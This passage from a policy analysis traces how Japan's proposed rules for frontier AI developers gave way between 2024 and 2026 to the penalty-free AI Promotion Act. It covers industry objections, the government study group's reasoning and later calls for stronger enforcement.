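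The volunteers left for later how large the penalties should be and when criminal penalties would be justified. For comparison, they cited the EU's maximum of 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover. The AI Promotion Act, which the Diet passed in 2025, has no penalties. The outline also gives the state no power to stop a release. A designated developer with all seven arrangements in place could still launch a dangerous model, and the state's main recourse would be to demand corrections.

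### BSA's objections

BSA is a trade group for software companies whose members include Microsoft, Amazon's cloud arm, IBM, Adobe and Salesforce. It sent the team its comments on the draft on 11 April 2024, the day the white paper came out and too late to influence it. BSA had already spoken to the team about regulation in May 2023. BSA (2024) supported the draft's aims and welcomed the role it gave to industry, but wanted large changes to the duties.

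BSA's main proposal was to regulate high-risk uses of AI instead of foundation models. Its examples included systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment. It argued that the capabilities of foundation models change too quickly for a stable legal definition, and that it makes no sense to burden harmless tools such as spam filters or software that blurs the background of a video call.

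The point about definitions is fair, and the volunteers themselves listed how to justify regulating foundation model developers among their open questions. The harmless tools are a weaker example, because the draft doesn't regulate spam filters. It would cover the developer of a large model even if some customers used it for trivial purposes, but the testing duty applies only in especially high-risk areas. BSA usefully suggests replacing "areas" with "uses". A hospital's appointment system and a system that decides who qualifies for treatment are both in medicine, but only the second is likely to do serious harm.

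Regulating how models are used would not address the two scenarios that worried the volunteers: a model whose design and security the government knows nothing about, and a developer that informs the Japanese government last. A bank that uses the model to assess loans can check whether the decisions are fair, but it can't stop thieves from stealing the weights from the developer's servers, and it may know no more about the training data than the government does.

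BSA also wanted to divide the duties between developers and deployers, the organisations that put AI systems to use. Developers know a system's training data and limitations, while deployers know how it is used and whom it affects. BSA doubted that duties on developers alone could achieve the draft's purpose. That doubt is reasonable, because the stated purpose of protecting citizens' rights from risks in the use of AI generally is much broader than the seven duties.

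But the volunteers did consider deployers. They placed frontier models in a wider scheme in which existing laws and the voluntary guidelines cover providers and users, and asked whether developers of frontier models needed further rules. This is close to BSA's advice that a new law should fill gaps without duplicating existing rules. The white paper also asks the government to consider whether it needs to revise the laws on medicine, finance and self-driving vehicles, where deployers' mistakes could be most serious. A narrower statement of purpose would have resolved much of this disagreement.

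BSA objected to compulsory outside testing because testers might expose trade secrets or security weaknesses, and because a separate team of the company's own employees could do the work. It added that there were few established ways to choose a competent auditor or decide which standards the auditor should apply.

The last argument was reasonable in 2024, and the white paper's request that AISI study third-party certification suggests that the team knew the field was immature. But seven months earlier, Adobe, IBM and Salesforce had all promised the White House that independent experts would do part of their testing, so they evidently thought some outside testing was possible. Their trade group must therefore have objected mostly to making such testing compulsory, and co-regulation would have let industry decide how much testing outsiders should do.

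BSA also read the duty on third-party vulnerability reports as a hint at external audits. The duty may be narrower than that, since the corresponding American commitment requires companies to make it easy for outsiders to report problems that remain after release. A public address for reports and a promise to fix what people find might be enough.

BSA asked for three confidentiality safeguards: officials should explain how a request for information relates to the law's purpose, keep the answers confidential, and let developers withhold information that might include trade secrets. It also feared that broad reporting duties would overwhelm regulators with paperwork. The outline does not cover confidentiality, even though the state would publish its assessments, so the first two safeguards would improve it with few drawbacks. The third could defeat the law's purpose, because developers would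 probably call the design, training data and security arrangements in the volunteers' first scenario trade secrets. A regulator could protect such information by limiting who reads the reports and leaving sensitive details out of what it publishes.

BSA's view of which companies should bear the main duties has varied with the proposal. In 2024 it warned against concentrating duties on foundation model developers. When the government consulted on a non-binding code for generative AI in January 2026, BSA complained that the code covered all developers and providers of generative AI products for the public, "rather than being limited to foundation model developers". The two positions are compatible, since the code dealt with intellectual property and transparency, which may call for a different division of duties. In both cases, though, BSA argued for lighter duties on at least some of its members.

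## What the government adopted and what it dropped, 2024 to 2026

The volunteers' outline never became a bill. Japan passed an AI law 13 months after the white paper, but it places most of its duties on the government and has no special rules for developers of frontier models. Support for regulating those developers had mostly disappeared by the end of 2024.

### The officials' paper of May 2024

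Officials on the government's AI Strategy Team began studying the case for regulation in November 2023, three months before the volunteers presented their draft. The team set out its thinking in May 2024 in *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (AI Strategy Team, 2024). It divided businesses by whether they develop AI or supply and use it, and by how much impact and risk the AI carries. It preferred voluntary guidelines for low-risk AI and existing industry laws for risky uses in fields such as medicine and transport. It considered a new law mainly for developers of high-impact, high-risk AI, such as large foundation models.

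Their sketch of such a law resembled the volunteers' draft in relying on co-regulation, with general duties to manage risk and disclose information. But the state and the private sector would write the detailed standards together at a specialist body such as AISI, so a developer couldn't write its own. The officials also suggested that, if a foreign developer ignored the rules, Japan could act where the developer's AI is supplied or used, an idea missing from the volunteers' outline.

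The AI Strategy Team was more cautious about legislation than the party. The white paper's safety chapter called minimal duties necessary, but the team asked whether Japan needed a law at all. The team also doubted that a model's size was a good guide to its risk, because performance might improve faster than size, and proposed considering size and purpose together.

### The study group prefers existing laws

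In July 2024 the government set up a study group on AI regulation under the AI Strategy Council. The group first met on 2 August. Three of the volunteers, Tonomura, Ikegai and Okada, took part. One member came from an association of consumer advisers, a kind of organisation that had not appeared at the party's hearings. No member represented writers or artists.

Companies gave the group conflicting advice on 12 September 2024, according to the minutes, AI制度研究会 (2024). Google wanted regulators to apply existing laws industry by industry and add rules only where they found gaps. The telecoms company NTT thought binding rules should be based on actual cases of harm. Microsoft's proposal was closer to the volunteers' draft. Developers would have to notify the government of very high-risk models, which the government would identify by the computing used to train them, and licensed infrastructure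 operators would check that developers had done so. The volunteers had not specified how the government would find out that a developer qualified, and Microsoft's proposal would have provided a way.

Several members of the study group concluded that Japan should collect cases first and tighten the rules step by step. One warned that voluntary rules alone lacked force.

The council and the study group approved a draft report on 26 December 2024 and issued the final version, *中間とりまとめ* (AI Strategy Council and study group, 2025), on 4 February 2025. They recommended relying on existing laws and voluntary action, and regulating only where voluntary efforts were unlikely to work. They still wanted a law to create a central body for AI policy and to let the government seek information from companies in Japan and abroad.

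The study group accepted that penalties make rules easier to enforce. But it worried that defining exactly what to forbid takes time, and that Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that they might hold back from useful research and new services. It argued that a law without penalties could still influence companies by stating their responsibilities. JEITA, an electronics industry association, pointed out that the argument about compliance is weaker because foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan.

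The report also includes a table matching AI risks with existing laws. Fraud using fake voices, for example, falls under the criminal code, and faulty self-driving cars fall under vehicle safety and product liability law. The only risk with no law listed is that people could lose control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do as wide a range of tasks as a human. This risk is also the closest to the white paper's concern with the most capable models. JEITA suggested that any new law should focus on risks that existing laws didn't cover, but the group recommended no specific rule for this one.

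A public consultation on the draft drew 4,557 comments, 4,217 of them from 1,868 individuals. The group's secretariat summarised them in *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025). Many individuals wanted a law with penalties, often because of deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) or the use of creative works without permission. Companies and industry bodies worried more about the burden of investigations and certification. In response, the group added examples of AI misuse that existing criminal law covers and suggested more topics for the government's guidelines, but it kept its approach.

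### The AI Promotion Act beside the draft law

Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba, Kishida's successor, ordered a bill at the meeting that approved the draft report. The upper house of the Diet gave final approval to the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and the Act came fully into force on 1 September. The table compares the volunteers' outline with the Act's text, as translated in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025).

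| Subject | Volunteers' draft, February 2024 | AI Promotion Act, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of large foundation models whom the state designates | All businesses that develop, supply or use AI; no designation |
| Main duties | Seven tasks, including safety testing and protecting model weights | Try to make active use of AI; cooperate with government measures |
| Detailed standards | Companies or industry bodies write them | The government writes guidelines, which companies follow voluntarily |
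| Reporting | Regular reports to the state or a third party | No regular reports |
| Investigation | Officials can demand information and inspect premises | The government analyses cases of harm but can't compel answers or enter premises |
| Penalties | Surcharges or criminal punishment | None |

The closest the Act comes to an obligation on companies is Article 7, under which businesses "must cooperate", while citizens and research institutes need only endeavour to do so. Hiroki Habuka, a fellow at the American think tank CSIS, describes all these duties as non-binding in CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*. His description does not reflect the difference in wording but is right about the effect, since a company that refuses to cooperate faces no penalty under the Act.

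If an image service is producing sexual deepfakes of real people, Article 16 lets the government analyse the case, consider countermeasures, and give the company guidance or advice. Officials can cite Article 7 when they ask how the service works and what the company has done to stop the abuse. If the company doesn't reply, officials have to turn to other laws, such as those on defamation, obscenity or personal data. Those laws have penalties, but the penalties generally apply after a violation, and none of the laws requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before release.

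The government might also name the company publicly. In May 2024 the AI Strategy Team noted calls for powers to order improvements and publish offenders' names, but the Act expressly provides for neither. An official English summary, Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*, lists "guidance, advice and announcement" among the government's tools. The Japanese version has "provision of information" instead of "announcement", which is closer to the Act. Naming a company would therefore have to rest on the power to provide information or on the Act's catch-all phrase, "other necessary measures". The threat of being named might work on a bank or large software company with a reputation to protect in Japan, but it is unlikely to work on an anonymous operator abroad.

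While the bill was in preparation, Ishiba said in a Diet debate about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that the law would let the government start with guidance and take stronger measures if that failed (Habuka, *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, CSIS). The Act doesn't specify any stronger measures.

### Why the developers' duties disappeared

In the same article, published soon after the final report, Habuka calls the study group's approach a "marked departure" from the proposals of early 2024. His explanations include the American turn against regulation, the LDP's loss of its majority in October 2024, and the difficulty of assessing the safety of advanced models. He adds that the group had already moved away from regulating only large foundation models before DeepSeek's cheap and capable model attracted worldwide attention in January 2025.

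American politics can explain only part of the change. The study group was already showing a preference for existing laws and evidence from cases at its September 2024 hearing, nearly two months before Donald Trump won the presidential election. He revoked the Biden order after the group had published its draft. When Microsoft pointed out the revocation in the consultation, the group corrected its description of American policy but kept its own approach. The election probably weakened Microsoft's proposal, because the company had defended a computing threshold partly by arguing that it would match American and European rules.

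The lost majority also came after the September hearing, and neither the minutes of that hearing nor the Cabinet Office's minutes of the December meeting mention it. It may still have discouraged ministers from attempting a more contentious bill. Public opinion was not an obvious obstacle to regulation. In a survey the study group cited, 77% of respondents in Japan thought AI needed regulation, and only 13% thought existing rules and laws made it safe to use.

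Doubts about model size fit the dates better, since officials had raised them in May 2024. At the September hearing, even Microsoft's representative, who thought computing was the best measure available, accepted that it might not remain so. These doubts are a reason to avoid a fixed threshold, but they don't justify dropping duties for developers. Both the volunteers and the officials had proposed considering purpose as well as size. The study group also did not rule out regulating powerful models later. It wrote that Japan needed to consider which factors should count, and that AI likely to cause serious harm might need rules.

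The difficulty of assessing models is also a plausible reason, given how few staff AISI had. But the most direct evidence is the reasoning in the study group's report, which relies on existing law and the fear of discouraging innovation. Three people who had written the draft law attended the December meeting that approved this approach, and the minutes record no objection. This doesn't show that they had changed their minds about frontier models, because the minutes don't identify speakers and the report left the question open.

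How large the departure looks depends partly on which earlier position it is measured against. The officials' paper of May 2024 only asked whether new regulation of large foundation models was necessary, although Habuka writes that it, like the party's draft, recommended such regulation. *日本初の「AI 法」が成立* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, describes the Act as no great change from earlier policy, and Habuka later called Japan's position "consistent and stable". The LDP said in 2026 that the framework it had proposed took shape in the Act.

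The party's claim is fair for much of its programme. It had asked in 2023 for a central body to steer AI policy, and it wanted to regulate mainly through guidelines. The Act created an AI Strategic Headquarters, made up of the prime minister and the whole cabinet, and requires the government to issue guidelines in line with international norms. But the claim doesn't hold for the draft law. "Marked departure" is a better description of what happened on rules for frontier developers, since the draft's main features were designation, specific duties and penalties.

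### The slogan in government and party documents

The government adopted the slogan more readily than the draft law. At the December 2024 meeting, Ishiba said he wanted Japan to become the country where AI is easiest to research, develop and implement. The recommendations in the white paper's first chapter describe the goal in almost the same way, but they also include having the best understanding of AI, which Ishiba left out. In his written remarks for the meeting, Taira, by then digital minister, credited the vision to the party's AI project team.

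The wording of the goal changed slightly before the Act. The draft report by the AI Strategic Council and AI Institutional Study Group, translated as *Interim Report (Tentative)*, refers to implementing AI, while the final version refers to using it. JEITA had suggested a similar change to emphasise use by businesses, but the secretariat only noted the comment. Google supported the goal in the consultation. One individual proposed replacing it with the aim of becoming the country with the least anxiety about generative AI.

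The official outline of the Act describes the aim as being the "friendliest country to develop and utilize AI". The phrase doesn't appear in the Act itself, so nobody can use it to challenge a government decision.

The slogan has since appeared in the national AI plans. Under the Act, the AI Strategic Headquarters drafts a plan, and the prime minister submits it to the cabinet for approval. The plan assigns work to ministries and doesn't bind companies. The cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025 and the second on 14 July 2026, and it intends to revise the plan every year in principle. In the second plan, the Cabinet Office says Japan will continue to aim to become "the most AI-friendly country in the world", but still leaves the choice of benchmarks for later.

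By then the party had a new goal. The Japanese edition of its new white paper, *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (自由民主党, 2026), proposes turning Japan into an "AI-driven nation". The LDP's subcommittee on AI and web3, which wrote the paper, argues that accepting AI is no longer enough now that AI agents can carry out tasks. It wants Japan to redesign industry, public administration, daily life and national security on the assumption that AI is available, which it calls "AI transformation". The government's plan adopted the same term three months later but also kept the old slogan.

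### Calls for stronger enforcement in 2026

The LDP also returned to the subject of penalties in April 2026, when a party panel asked the government to consider them for companies that ignore requests for information, as UPI (2026) reported. The panel complained that foreign AI services had produced images and videos resembling Japanese anime and manga characters without permission. It wanted to require their operators to explain how they prevent this, how they handle training data and what they have done to correct problems. CoinGeek's *Japan weighs strict AI rules as copyright fears mount* also links the proposal to concern about copyright.

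Such a penalty would bring back one element of the volunteers' draft, punishment for failing to report to the state, and would make the Act's duty to cooperate enforceable in at least some cases. But unlike the draft, the proposal would target companies whose products harm creators or victims of deepfakes, largely regardless of the size or abilities of their models. A small company whose image generator copies manga characters could face questions and a penalty. The developer of a far more capable model might face neither if its product caused no such complaints, even if the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Some large companies with highly capable models would also be questioned, but because of harm to creators or deepfake victims.

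The English edition of *AI White Paper 2.0* describes a shift "From 'More or Less Regulation' to 'Designing Trust'", one of three changes in thinking that the Liberal Democratic Party says an AI-driven nation requires. The paper combines soft and hard law and calls for stronger measures against infringements of creators' rights, according to MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation* (2026). The party calls this approach "responsible" agile governance, and the government's July plan uses the same phrase.

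The July plan focuses more on frontier models than the party's call for penalties did. The Cabinet Office promises to review AI rules, including the Act itself, "proactively and continuously", citing the arrival of highly capable frontier AI as a reason. It is particularly concerned about systems that find and attack software weaknesses without human direction. AISI is to evaluate frontier models with national security in mind, and the government wants to use its results in rules, guidelines and the work of ministries.

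This revives part of the volunteers' concern about powerful foreign models. But the plan doesn't require developers to give AISI access to their models or to report test results, and it doesn't commit the government to adding penalties to the Act. AISI can examine a product already on sale, but it would need the developer's agreement to test a model before release or inspect its weights.

The legal position had changed little by August 2026, when the law firm newsletter *日本の AI 法制* (One Asia Lawyers Group, 2026) described Article 7 as in effect the only provision of the Act addressed to companies. The firm nevertheless warned clients not to ignore AI governance. The government had set out the conduct it expects in guidelines issued under the Act in December 2025 and in a new version of the AI Guidelines for Business in March 2026. The firm also told clients to treat the current law as transitional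 because of the promised review.
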